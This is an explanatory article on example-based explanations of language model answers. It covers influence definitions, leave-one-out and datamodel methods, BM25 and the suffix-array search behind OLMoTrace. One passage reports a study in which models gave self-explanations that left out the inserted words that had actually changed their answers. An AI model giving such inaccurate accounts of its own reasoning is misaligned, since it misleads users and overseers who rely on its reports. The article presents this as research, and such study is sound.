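# Explaining a language model's answer by showing the texts behind it

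## What an example-based explanation is

An example-based explanation of a language model's answer is a small set of texts shown next to the answer and meant to explain why the model gave it. The texts usually come from the model's training data, the documents it learned from. For example, if someone asks a chatbot about Seattle and it answers "The Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", the explanation might include an old web page about the fair or a trivia question with the same date in it.

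The sentence comes from a real model, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses it to demonstrate a tool that searches a model's entire training data for the words of its answer. The tool comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute. Such tools appeal partly because people often explain things to one another by example, and partly because a model gets most of its abilities from its training data. But a text can resemble an answer without having helped to produce it, and the text that helped most may look nothing like the answer. So the main question about this kind of explanation is how often the texts shown are the ones that shaped the answer.

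### How a language model learns from text

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give a toy example with four words to choose from. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write an answer, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Multiplying the probabilities of the picked tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. Researchers mean this probability when they ask whether a training text made the Space Needle answer more likely.

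The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in its calculations, usually billions of them. Training sets the parameters. At each position in a training text, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next and computes a loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction was:

loss = −log (probability that the model gave to the actual next token)

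If the next word in the toy example is "all", the loss is −log 0.44, or about 0.82. If it is "that", the loss is −log 0.08, or about 2.53. A perfect prediction would have a loss of zero. The program averages the loss over a batch of text and then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. The gradient of a text is the direction and amount by which each parameter would change in response to that text. (Strictly, the mathematical gradient points towards higher loss, and training steps the opposite way.)

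Training keeps no record of sources. Each training text slightly adjusts the same parameters as every other text and is then no longer used. A model can still reproduce a passage word for word, but it does so from parameters that billions of other documents have also adjusted. Nothing in the finished model links "1962" to a particular web page, so finding the page requires a separate method.

Before it produces the final probabilities, the model turns the text into long lists of numbers, called representations, at each layer of calculation. Two texts that the model processes in much the same way have representations that lie close together, so researchers can look for similar texts without relying on shared words.

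Training usually runs in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of mostly web text. Fine-tuning continues the same next-token training on a much smaller set of example instructions and good responses. In the last stage, people or programs judge the model's answers, and further training, often by reinforcement learning, makes the answers they prefer more likely. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models trained in these stages. Pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then 50 or 100 billion more to teach the model to handle long documents. After that came fine-tuning, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. The Allen Institute publishes the data for every stage, so outsiders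 can search it for the texts behind an answer, whereas for most commercial models only the company could do this.

The training stages differ greatly in size. For an earlier model in the family, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, Liu and colleagues count about 3.2 billion training documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. Only 1.6 billion of those tokens, roughly one in 2,900, come after pretraining and its follow-up stage, yet the model learns to answer questions from them. The date in the Space Needle answer probably comes from pretraining, and the habit of replying with one plain sentence from fine-tuning, so an explanation could include texts from either stage. Reinforcement learning is harder to explain this way because the model trains largely on answers it generated itself, and there may be no human-written text behind those answers to show.

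### The definition and its history

Example-based explanation is older than language models. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) defines it as a family of methods that explain a model through data points or parts of them, such as a crop from a picture. The survey covers only examples drawn from the training data, not artificial ones. It distinguishes similar examples, which lie closest to the case in question, from influential instances, which had the greatest impact on the model during training. *Example-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter aim for the field: "to establish causal links between training data and model behavior". A method that only finds similar examples meets the survey's definition but not this aim. The broader definition is a more useful starting point because it leaves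 open whether a given explanation succeeds.

For language models, the set also has to be small. Methods that estimate the effect of training texts typically score every text in a collection, but nobody can make sense of thousands of documents, as Schoenegger and Roth (2026) point out in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*. In their experiments, they scored about 86,600 training examples for each answer and then picked 1, 5, 10 or 25 to show. An explanation can therefore go wrong in the scoring, the picking or both.

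The early work dealt with classifiers, programs that sort cases into fixed categories or predict a single number. It grew out of case-based reasoning, a branch of AI in which a system handles a new problem by looking up similar old ones. Neural networks predicted better, but their predictions came without explanations, so researchers paired each network with a case-based system that used the same data to find past cases that explained the prediction. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, checked 1,102 search results for such pairs and found 34 papers describing 21 distinct systems. The first date from 1999, when two groups came up with the idea separately.

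In South Korea, Shin and Park measured how much a network relied on each input feature. One of their measures set a feature to zero and recorded how far the prediction moved, averaged over the training set. The features that mattered most to the network then counted most in the search for similar cases. In Los Angeles, Rich Caruana and colleagues worked with a network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. For a new patient they took the activations of the network's hidden units, which amount to a representation of the patient, and computed the distance to the same list for every patient in the training data:

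distance(x, x′) = ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

Here h(x) is the list of hidden-unit values for patient x, and the bars stand for straight-line distance. The patient at the smallest distance was used as the explanatory case. Two patients with rather different charts could count as similar if the network processed them alike, so the measure depended on the model as well as the data. Keane and Kenny note that the 1999 paper has no detailed results on how well the method worked and no trials with users.

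Nugent and Cunningham (2005), working in Dublin, took the idea further in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*. They varied the features of a new case slightly, observed how the black box's output changed, and used the results to decide which features should count when searching for cases near that case. They later argued in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* (Cunningham and Nugent, 2009) that the nearest past case, though the obvious choice, often makes a poor explanation, and that a system should pick cases for how well they explain. Few researchers tested such claims on people. Keane and Kenny found adequate user tests in fewer than five of the papers they examined.

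Language models changed the problem in two ways. First, a classifier has a short list of possible outputs, whereas a language model can express the same thing in countless ways. *Explanation in the Era of LLMs*, a conference tutorial (Marasović and Ye, 2024), describes how this changed what researchers ask about a training example. They used to ask how removing it would change the loss on a test case, and they now ask how removing it would change the probability of a given completion. Second, what counts as a case has changed. A pneumonia record covers one patient with one outcome, whereas a training document may be a long web page, one among billions, with a single sentence about the Space Needle.

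### What it is easily confused with

Several other things appear beside a model's answer and look like explanations of it. The closest in appearance is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents from a database before the model answers and adds them to the prompt. Liu and colleagues cite Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews as examples. On the screen the result can look identical to an example-based explanation, with an answer on one side and a panel of documents on the other. But the fetched documents were part of the model's input, and as Jurafsky and Martin explain, text in a prompt leaves the parameters as they were. This makes its effect easy to test: delete the document from the prompt, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. A training text acted earlier, through the parameters, and the equivalent test means training the model again. (Even a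 fetched document may have made no difference. A model that already gives "1962" a high probability will produce it with or without a page about the fair in its prompt.)

Another common method highlights the words in the prompt that mattered most. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Usable XAI*, describe the simplest version. Remove or replace one word of the prompt, and measure how much the probability of the answer falls:

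importance of word n = p(answer | prompt) − p(answer | prompt with word n changed)

If the question was "What was the Space Needle built for?", changing "Needle" would presumably lower the answer's probability far more than changing "the". This helps identify which part of the question the model responded to, but not where the model got 1962. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts explanation methods by whether they attribute an output to features of the input, training data, or components inside the model. Highlighting belongs to the first group, and the search for influential training texts belongs to the second.

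A user can also ask the model why it gave an answer, but the reply is generated text too and may not describe how the model reached that answer. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* by inserting a word or phrase into a question. In their example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model says that Jordan wants to be helpful. If the word "secretly" is inserted, the model might instead say that Jordan wants to take credit for the work, and a faithful explanation should then mention "secretly". Across many such questions, the researchers measured the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. The correlation was near zero for two models with 8 billion parameters each, and special training raised it to as much as 0.664.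 The models had the inserted words in the prompt when they wrote their explanations. A model doesn't have its training texts there, so there is even less reason to trust it when it names its sources from memory.

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes plausible explanations, which make sense to the reader, from faithful ones, which reflect what actually produced the output. Sun's thesis is about highlighted words and written explanations, but the distinction matters at least as much for example texts. A well-written page on the 1962 fair looks like an excellent explanation of the Space Needle answer even if the model never trained on it.

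Explaining a new answer by showing earlier texts also resembles citing legal precedent. A court cites earlier cases with similar facts, and anyone who doubts its decision can look them up and argue that they do not fit. Case-based reasoning works in much the same way, and Keane and Kenny describe it as reasoning from precedent. But the comparison assumes that the cited cases influenced the decision, and for a language model, the influence of the texts on the answer needs to be tested.

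### Four texts for one answer

What, then, should appear beside "The Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair"? There are at least four candidates, illustrated here with invented texts:

- A text with the same words, such as a travel blog that contains the sentence exactly. This is a verbatim match, and it depends on small details of wording. The usual name of the event is "World's Fair", and a page that uses it stops matching after "1962".
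- A text on the same subject, such as a visitor's guide that covers the tower's height, its lifts and the view, and never mentions the fair.
- A text that states the fact, such as "Seattle put up its best-known landmark for the Century 21 Exposition, the fair it held in 1962". This is a supporting text. It shares hardly any words with the answer, but a reader could use it to check the claim.
- A text whose removal from the training data would change the answer, or at least its probability. It might be any of the texts above. It might also be a list of world's fairs and the landmarks that cities built for them, or a fine-tuning example that answers a question about the Eiffel Tower in the same one-sentence form.

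Only the last of these properties is influence, a causal effect on the answer, and nobody can recognise it by reading the text. A reader can see the other properties, but they vary independently of influence. For example, an article published after training ended may fully support the answer, though it cannot have influenced it. A page with the wrong year can influence the answer by making "1962" less likely. Liu and colleagues say that users of their tool, which finds verbatim matches, should not treat the documents it retrieves as causes of the answer or as evidence that the answer is true.

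## What it means for a text to have influenced an answer

A text can share an answer's words, resemble it, support it or influence it, as the four Space Needle texts illustrated. Exact definitions keep the four relations apart:

- A text shares words with an answer if a run of words, say five or more, appears identically in both. A looser version uses BM25, a standard search formula that scores a text by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight.
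- A text is similar to an answer if the two lie close together on some stated measure, such as the distance between their representations in the model. Without a measure the word has no exact meaning, and two measures can disagree about the same pair.
- A text supports an answer if it states or implies what the answer says.
- A text influenced an answer if the model would have given that answer a different probability after training without the text.

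Influence depends on how a particular model was trained, whereas word sharing, similarity and support depend only on the text, the answer and perhaps a measure. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls support "corroborative attribution" and influence "contributive attribution", because researchers had been using "attribution" for both.

Each relation can hold without the other three. The texts in this table are invented, and the answer is again "The Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair".

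| Text | Shares words | Similar | Supports | Influenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A club history, posted after training: "The grandstand was built for the 1962 season" | yes | no | no | no |
| A review, posted after training, of lunch at the top of Seattle's best-known tower | no | yes | no | no |
| A long report on drains, issued after training, with one footnote saying that Seattle put up its tower for the fair it held in 1962 | no | no | yes | no |
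| A price list of 1962 cars in the training data, which made the model slightly readier to write that year | no | no | no | yes |

The first three texts appeared too late to influence anything, and the price list gets its "yes" by stipulation.

A text can closely match a question's wording yet rank low for estimated influence. In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) ranked 100,000 documents by estimated influence and by BM25, which scores word overlap. For a question about opening locked doors, a document about Scrum, a way of running software projects, ranked third by BM25 and 9,772nd by estimated influence.

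### The leave-one-out effect

The usual way to make influence exact is to imagine training the model twice, once on all the data and once on all the data except one text:

leave-one-out effect = p(answer | prompt, trained on all texts) − p(answer | prompt, trained on all texts but one)

A positive effect means that the text made the answer more likely. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for any measurement of the model, so the loss could replace the probability. The choice matters for rare answers. A fall in probability from 0.80 to 0.79 raises the loss by about 0.01, while an equal fall from 0.02 to 0.01 raises it by 0.69.

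Nobody computes the leave-one-out effect for every text in a large model's training data, because each text would require a full retraining. Influence functions avoid the retraining by estimating the effect from gradients. But the effect itself gives odd results in some common situations, which limits how useful even an accurate estimate can be.

Comparing the model's answers with and without a text in its training data works best for a fact with a single source. Suppose that only one text in the training data, a village newsletter, gives the year the village clock tower was built. Trained with the newsletter, the model gives the right year a probability of 0.78. Trained without it, the model gives that year a probability of 0.05. (These numbers and the later ones about the clock tower are invented.) The newsletter's effect is 0.73, so it is plainly the text to show.

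*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) also reports large effects of single texts, in small language models trained on news articles. One text was a Reuters article about archaeologists finishing a dig in a cliffside cave in Israel. Models trained on it predicted 38 percentage points more of its words correctly than models that weren't. A copy of the article from a second web address was among the texts held back for testing, so the researchers could trace the models' success on that copy to one training text.

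### Two copies, a thousand copies, and a wrong date

Now suppose that the newsletter appears twice in the training data, at two web addresses.

| Copies in the training data | Probability of the right year |
|---|---|
| both | 0.80 |
| only the first | 0.78 |
| only the second | 0.78 |
| neither | 0.05 |

The two newsletters contain the same wording, and the model could have learned the date only from that wording. Removing either copy lowers the probability by 0.02, but removing both lowers it by 0.75. Philosophers call this overdetermination, which means that each of two causes would have been enough, so the result hardly depends on either one alone. The two leave-one-out effects add up to 0.04, about a twentieth of the copies' combined effect. A ranking by leave-one-out effect would place both newsletters below any other text with an effect of 0.03, so the reader might never see the wording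 that gave the model the date.

Web data contains many copies of the same text. Zhang and colleagues studied about 38,000 news articles that each had at least one near-duplicate in the training data, and found that the more near-duplicates an article had, the less its own presence affected how well models predicted it (a correlation of −0.39). Individual stock-market notices that differed only in the company and the prices had almost no effect. Earlier studies found that models reproduce a passage more readily the more often it occurs in the data, so the passages that a model is most likely to repeat word for word are often those for which no single copy has much influence.

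If a model ends an answer with a cliché such as "Rome wasn't built in a day", a search may find the phrase on thousands of pages, and removing any one of them has no measurable effect. The phrase still came from the training texts, but it would be wrong to present one page as its source. An explanation could show one page as an example and give the number of others that contain the phrase. Usually, no single text probably has a measurable influence. For most of the test articles that Zhang and colleagues examined, every training text had an influence close to zero.

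Influence can also be negative. Suppose that another page gives the wrong year for the clock tower, and that the model gives the right year a probability of 0.80 but would give it 0.86 without that page. The page's effect is −0.06. Texts like this tend to resemble the answer closely, as a page with the wrong date resembles one with the right date. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern in image classifiers, where the training pictures that counted most against a correct label were mostly lookalikes from other classes. Anders and colleagues define influence as the size of the change without its sign, and rank documents that way. A page that contradicts the answer can therefore rank first, and a reader needs to know that the model gave its answer in spite of that page.

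### Removing groups of texts

The obvious repair for duplicates is to remove several texts at once:

group effect = p(answer | prompt, trained on all texts) − p(answer | prompt, trained on all texts outside the group)

For the two newsletters this gives 0.75, which is correct. Choosing the group is difficult because a collection of n texts has 2ⁿ possible groups. One can guess which texts belong together when they are copies, but texts that don't look alike can also have the same effect on an answer.

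Ilyas and colleagues searched for the smallest group of training pictures whose removal would make an image classifier get a given test picture wrong. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training pictures. For about half of the test pictures they examined, removing 250 or fewer well-chosen training pictures was enough, and for a fifth of them, removing fewer than 40 was enough. Mislabeling training pictures had a stronger effect than removing them, with 35 wrong labels being enough for half of the test set.

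With facts, the natural group is every text that mentions the fact. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) review several such experiments in *Under the Influence*. Two teams deleted or anonymised mentions of certain people and places, retrained the model and found that it learned fewer of the related facts. But another team found that models could recall some facts even though no training text mentioned both things the fact connects, such as a person and a birthplace. The team attributed this to good guesses about likely answers and to learning from related facts. An answer like that has no supporting texts to remove, and the influential texts would be those that merely make it a sensible guess.

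### Why the same experiment can come out differently

Training starts from random parameter values and goes through the texts in a random order. A number called the seed fixes both, and a different seed gives a different model even on identical data. If one model is trained with a text and another without it, the difference between them therefore comes partly from the text and partly from this randomness, and a single comparison cannot show how much comes from each.

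Measuring the influence of one text can take hundreds of training runs. Suppose the probability of an answer varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and removing one text lowers the average probability by 0.01. Estimating that difference with a standard error of 0.005 requires 200 runs with the text and 200 without. These numbers are invented, but one text in a large collection would probably have an effect smaller than 0.01.

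Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that influence should be defined by comparing the distribution of results from many training runs on the full data with the distribution from many runs without the text. The simplest comparison is between the averages, but it can miss a change in how much the results vary. In a small curve-fitting experiment they ran, removing one data point moved the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary far more between runs. A training text could matter in the same way. Without it, half of the runs might give "1962" a probability of 0.99 and the other half 0.61, which leaves the average at 0.80.

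Earlier researchers had reported that influence functions predict the results of leave-one-out retraining badly. Mlodozeniec and colleagues attribute much of this to noise in the retraining, writing that "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy." If retrained models differ from one another by more than the effect in question, even a perfect estimate of the average effect will match a single retraining poorly. The estimates can also be unstable. In *f-INE* (2025), each of three standard estimation methods gave the same training example very different scores when only the order of the data changed.

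Zhang and colleagues dealt with the noise by brute force. For each of three collections of about 2.1 million documents, they trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of the documents. Any given text was then in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300, and its influence was the difference between the two averages:

influence = average result of the models trained with the text − average result of the models trained without it

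This method uses the same 400 models for every text, so it takes far less computation than retraining separately for each one. Rankings from separate batches of about 100 models already agreed closely. The models were small, with about 112 million parameters each, and training a leading model 400 times would be too expensive for anyone.

Averaging also changes the question. A reader who asks why a chatbot said "1962" is asking about one model from one training run, while the average describes a text's effect across all the models that the same recipe might have produced. Repeating the original run with the same seed and leaving out only the text does address that one model, but the result might be an accident of the seed. The two approaches should mostly agree for a fact that appears in only one text, because the effect is large compared with the noise. When a text's effect is tiny, the claim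 that it influenced this answer may have no stable truth value that anyone could check.

### Predicting what happens when many texts go missing

Training on random subsets also lets researchers handle groups. A datamodel, as Ilyas and colleagues define it, is a simple formula that predicts a model's output from a list of which training examples were present. They train many models on random subsets, record each model's output for one test case, and fit a weight for every training example:

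predicted output = constant + sum of the weights of the examples in the subset

For CIFAR-10, the researchers trained 300,000 models on random halves of the data. The formulas' predictions had a correlation of more than 0.99 with the actual results, averaged over repeated runs. The formulas also worked for groups that the researchers picked on purpose. When they removed between 10 and 1,280 pictures that seemed important for a test picture, the predicted and actual effects had a rank correlation of 0.98.

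The two newsletters show what the weights mean. If each subset contains a random half of the data, the four rows of the table above occur equally often. The weight of one copy is then the average probability with it minus the average without it:

(0.80 + 0.78)/2 − (0.78 + 0.05)/2 = 0.79 − 0.415 = 0.375

Each copy gets half of the joint effect, so neither disappears from the ranking. The weights correctly predict that removing both copies causes a fall of 0.75. But they also predict that removing only one causes a fall of 0.375, when the actual fall is 0.02. This error occurs because a sum of fixed weights cannot represent a case where either copy is enough on its own.

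The weight also depends on the size of the subsets. If each contains 90% of the data, the other copy is nearly always present when one is left out, and the weight drops to about 0.09. If each contains 10%, the other copy is usually missing too, and the weight rises to about 0.66. Ilyas and colleagues describe the same trade-off for pictures, where small subsets reveal the effects of large groups of similar examples and large subsets suit cases that depend on a few unusual ones. Even small subsets don't help when a text has thousands of copies. With just 20 other copies, a random quarter of the data lacks all of them only about 0.3% of the time.

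Datamodels need too many training runs for large language models, but the idea behind them provides a standard test for cheaper methods. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, call it the linear datamodeling score. A researcher trains models on a set of random subsets, usually 100 to 500 of them, and records how each responds to the query. For every subset, the researcher adds up the scores that the method gave to the texts in it. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the sums and the actual results:

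linear datamodeling score = rank correlation (actual outputs, summed scores)

A score of 1 means the method puts the subsets in the right order, and a score near 0 means its numbers don't help predict the effect of training on those subsets. This is a stricter check than judging whether the top-ranked texts look plausible, which Park and colleagues consider subjective and unreliable. But the score depends only on the order, so in the newsletter example, weights of 0.375 score 1 by ordering all four rows correctly, although they overstate the effect of removing one copy almost twentyfold. A high score is therefore good evidence that the method works for random groups of texts, but weaker evidence that it is right about the single text a reader is shown.

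### One more training step

For a large language model, even a hundred retrainings are out of the question. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, use a cheaper experiment that adds a text instead of removing one. They take the finished model, keep the training settings from pretraining, and carry out a single further training step on the text. They call this a tail-patch step, since it patches something onto the end of training. The result is the change in the answer's probability:

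tail-patch effect = p(answer | prompt, after one more step on the text) − p(answer | prompt, before it)

To judge a retrieval method, they average this change over the method's ten top-ranked texts for each query and then over all queries. The test needs no retraining, and it can still register a text that has a duplicate. Because the two newsletters are identical, a step on either gives the same result, which can be well above zero even though removing one copy would have changed almost nothing.

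But the test measures how a text would change the model now, which may differ from how it changed the model during training. A recent article on the Space Needle could raise the probability of "1962" even if it was never in the training data and so had no influence. This could happen in one of Chang and colleagues' experiments, which drew the candidates from a separate set of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences rather than from the web pages used to train the model. (Sentences that stated the fact in question raised its probability less than the sentences chosen by their influence estimate.) The test can also miss a text that did influence the model. Once a model predicts a text almost perfectly, as it may after training on many copies, the text's gradient is small and another training step on it changes little, even if the model learned the fact when it first encountered the text.

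The tail-patch test is still a causal experiment, because someone changes the training and observes the result. It gives good evidence that a text can make the model more likely to give an answer. Further argument is needed to show that the text did so in the original run, starting with proof that it was in the training data.

### When the model wrote some of its own training texts

All these definitions require a fixed collection of texts from which one can be removed. The later stages of training fit this requirement less well. In preference training, each item is a pair of answers and a verdict on which is better, and training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Removing an item therefore means removing the whole pair and its verdict. Showing a reader only the preferred answer would leave out the other answer and the verdict, and swapping the verdict would reverse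 the effect without changing either text.

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it wrote itself. These answers count as training texts, but they also depend on everything the model had learned before. Suppose a model learned from one web page that the Space Needle dates from 1962, wrote this in an answer during reinforcement learning, and received a high score for it. The page then influences the finished model both directly and through that answer. If a researcher removes the page but keeps the answer in the training data, the model can still learn the date from the answer, so the page will seem to have mattered less than it did.

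Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, separates the two experiments. In a replay, the researcher reduces or removes the effect of one item and then trains on exactly the same later data. In the alternative, the changed model generates new data and trains on that. For a slight change in an item's weight, the results are related like this:

full effect = average replay effect + effect of the change in later data

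With a fixed collection of texts, the last term is zero, but in reinforcement learning it can be large enough to reverse the answer. Rege proves this for a learner that repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown rewards. An early failure can look harmful in a replay, yet it may have improved the later data by steering the learner towards better choices. Rege also proves that replays cannot in general supply the missing term, even if someone ran one for every possible sequence of later data, because they show only how the learner responds to given data, not which data a changed learner would have produced.

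When training steps are small, the gap shrinks roughly with the square of the step size, so a replay may often be an acceptable approximation. That result, too, comes from the two-option problem, but a language model goes through many rounds of writing and scoring. Rege classifies recent methods for tracing influence in reinforcement learning and finds that most either keep the later data fixed or cover only a short stretch of training. A text that such a method ranks low may still have shaped an answer by affecting what the model wrote later in training.

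## Finding texts that share the answer's words

Measuring influence directly takes many training runs, and even estimating it takes a great deal of computation. The tools that ordinary users can try therefore start with a search for texts that share words with the answer, which takes much less computation. Such a search needs the answer and a collection of texts, but not the model. It can score whole texts by the words they share with the answer, in any order, or it can look for verbatim matches. OLMoTrace, the tool that found the Space Needle sentence, finds training texts by verbatim match and then sorts them with BM25, which scores them by shared words.

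### Scoring texts by shared words

BM25 grew out of work at City University in London in the 1980s and 1990s. For each word in the query, it multiplies a weight for rarity by a factor for how often the word occurs in the text, and then adds up the results. With the usual settings, which *Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge* (2025) lists in its description of a study aid for students, the formula is:

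score = sum over the query words of weight × 2.5f / (f + 1.5 × (0.25 + 0.75 × text length / average length))

weight = log((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) + 1)

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the text, N is the number of texts in the collection, and n is the number of texts that contain the word.

Suppose that a collection has 1,000 texts with an average length of 100 words, and that the query is "the Space Needle 1962". (The numbers are invented.)

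| Word | Texts that contain it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| the | 990 | 0.01 |
| space | 30 | 3.49 |
| 1962 | 20 | 3.89 |
| needle | 5 | 5.20 |

The word "the" has almost no weight because nearly every text contains it. The +1 in the formula keeps that weight above zero. An older version in *Integrating the Probabilistic Models BM25/BM25F into Lucene* (2009) has no +1 and would give "the" a weight of −4.55, so a text would lose points for containing it.

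Now take three texts from the collection:

| Text | Length | the | space | needle | 1962 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A page about the tower | 100 words | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12.60 |
| A sewing guide | 100 words | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 10.43 |
| A history of Seattle | 400 words | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.37 |

In a text of average length, a word that occurs once contributes exactly its weight. Six occurrences contribute only twice the weight, and the contribution can never exceed 2.5 times the weight. This limit keeps a text from ranking first by repeating one word. The history of Seattle contains the same query words as the page about the tower but scores less than half as much because it is four times as long.

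The sewing guide beats the history even though it has nothing to do with Seattle. A longer query usually prevents this, since a sewing guide is unlikely to contain "Seattle", "built" and "fair" as well. But BM25 ignores word order and meaning, and it gives the same scores whichever model wrote the answer. It measures shared words and nothing else, so a high score is no proof of influence. (The document about Scrum ranked far higher by BM25 than by estimated influence.)

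### Looking up a phrase in trillions of words

Scanning trillions of tokens for verbatim matches each time a user asks about an answer would take too long, so the texts have to be indexed beforehand. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine that does this with a suffix array, a list of every position in a collection of texts, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows.

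A collection with a single sentence is enough to show how this works. Take "the tower opened and the fair opened". It has seven words, so there are seven positions to start reading from:

| Place in the list | Starts at word | Text from there to the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | and the fair opened |
| 2 | 6 | fair opened |
| 3 | 7 | opened |
| 4 | 3 | opened and the fair opened |
| 5 | 5 | the fair opened |
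| 6 | 1 | the tower opened and the fair opened |
| 7 | 2 | tower opened and the fair opened |

The suffix array is the middle column: 4, 6, 7, 3, 5, 1, 2. Sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other. "Opened" occupies places 3 and 4, so it occurs twice, at words 7 and 3. To find those places, the program compares the phrase with the entry in the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain it, and repeats. Searching a list of a trillion entries takes about 40 steps.

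Infini-gram works with tokens instead of words. It uses two bytes to store each token and five for the token's entry in the array, so the index for the 4.6 trillion tokens behind OLMo-2-32B-Instruct takes up about 32 terabytes and stays on disk. Building the index for a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens took about two days, and the engine then counted a phrase of any length in less than 20 milliseconds on average.

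To explain an answer, however, a tool has to work out which phrases to look up. Suppose a model trained only on the sentence above answers "the fair opened and the tower closed". The task is to find the longest phrase, starting from the first word, that appears in the training data. The slow way is to look up "the", then "the fair", then "the fair opened", adding one word at a time until a lookup fails.

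OLMoTrace needs only one lookup. It searches for the entire answer. The search fails, but it ends where the answer would stand in the sorted list, between places 5 and 6. The entry just before that point is "the fair opened", which matches the first three words of the answer. The entry just after it matches only "the". The longest match is therefore "the fair opened".

Checking the two neighbours of the answer's place in the list is enough, because no other entry can have a longer match. If an entry starts with the same four words as the answer, it belongs to a block of entries that all start with those words. The answer's place is inside that block or at its edge, so at least one of its two neighbours starts with them too.

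The tool does the same from every other starting word, all at once:

| Starting word of the answer | Longest match |
|---|---|
| the | the fair opened |
| fair | fair opened |
| opened | opened and the |
| and | and the |
| the | the tower |
| tower | tower |
| closed | none |

It then drops every run that lies inside a longer one, such as "fair opened". This leaves three maximal matches: "the fair opened", "opened and the" and "the tower". They cover every word of the answer except "closed", even though the answer contradicts the only sentence in the training data.

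### From matches to a panel of documents

In the real tool, a matching run may not begin or end in the middle of a word or continue past the end of a sentence or a line. The shortcut of doing one lookup per starting position makes the search practical. The tool's lead developer calculates in *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025) that an answer of 450 tokens contains about 100,000 possible runs. Looking up each of them would take 97 million disk reads, or 20 minutes. With the shortcut, Liu and colleagues need 960 disk reads for each token of the answer, so a 100-token answer takes about 1.2 seconds.

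Most of the matches are dull. Nearly every answer contains phrases like "as well as the" that occur all over the web, so the next step keeps only the rarest runs. The tool multiplies together the frequencies of a run's tokens in the training data:

unigram probability of a run = frequency of token 1 × frequency of token 2 × … × frequency of the last token

Suppose the frequencies are 0.005 for "as", 0.001 for "well", 0.05 for "the", 0.00005 for "Space" and 0.000002 for "Needle". Multiplying them gives "as well as the" a score of about 1.3 in a billion and "Space Needle" a score of 1 in 10 billion. The tool keeps the lowest-scoring runs, so it prefers "Space Needle" even though it is shorter. It keeps one run for every 20 tokens of the answer, or 23 for an answer of 458 tokens. Liu and colleagues first tried keeping the longest runs, but the documents found that way were less relevant.

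For each remaining run, the tool fetches the documents that contain it, or a random ten if there are more than ten. The Space Needle sentence comes with ten documents, the maximum, so the training data may well contain others. Random selection is a reasonable way to show how a phrase is used, but it isn't based on how much each document affected the model.

The tool then merges overlapping runs into one highlight, and merges excerpts that come from the same document. Merging makes the screen easier to read, but it can mislead. In the example of the fair and the tower, the three matches overlap. If all three passed the filter, the user would see "the fair opened and the tower" as a single highlight, even though no training text contains that phrase. *Going beyond open data* (Liu, 2025), the post that introduced the tool, mentions that the parts of a highlight may come from different documents.

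Finally, the tool ranks the documents by BM25. The query is the user's prompt together with the answer, and the collection contains only the documents fetched for that answer, each cut to about 500 tokens around the match. A colour marks each document's relevance as high, medium or low. In the developers' tests with people, BM25 did roughly as well as neural models that compare texts by meaning, and it doesn't need expensive graphics processors.

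### How well the documents fit the answer

Liu and colleagues tested the tool on 98 conversations that people at the Allen Institute (Ai2) had with its models. The answers averaged 458 tokens. Running on one machine without a graphics processor, the tool took an average of 4.46 seconds per answer to find the matches in 3.2 billion documents and fetch the excerpts.

They also measured relevance on a scale from 0 to 3. For a question about breast cancer symptoms, a document about heart attack symptoms would score 0, one about cancer in general 1, one about a side effect of breast cancer treatment 2, and one about a symptom of breast cancer 3. One expert scored the five top-ranked documents for each conversation. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored them by the same rules, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the expert's. The developers used GPT-4o's scores to adjust the tool.

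| Settings and judge | Average score, first document | Average score, top five | Top five scoring 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early settings, human expert | 1.90 | 1.43 | 46.2% |
| Early settings, GPT-4o | 1.73 | 1.28 | 47.0% |
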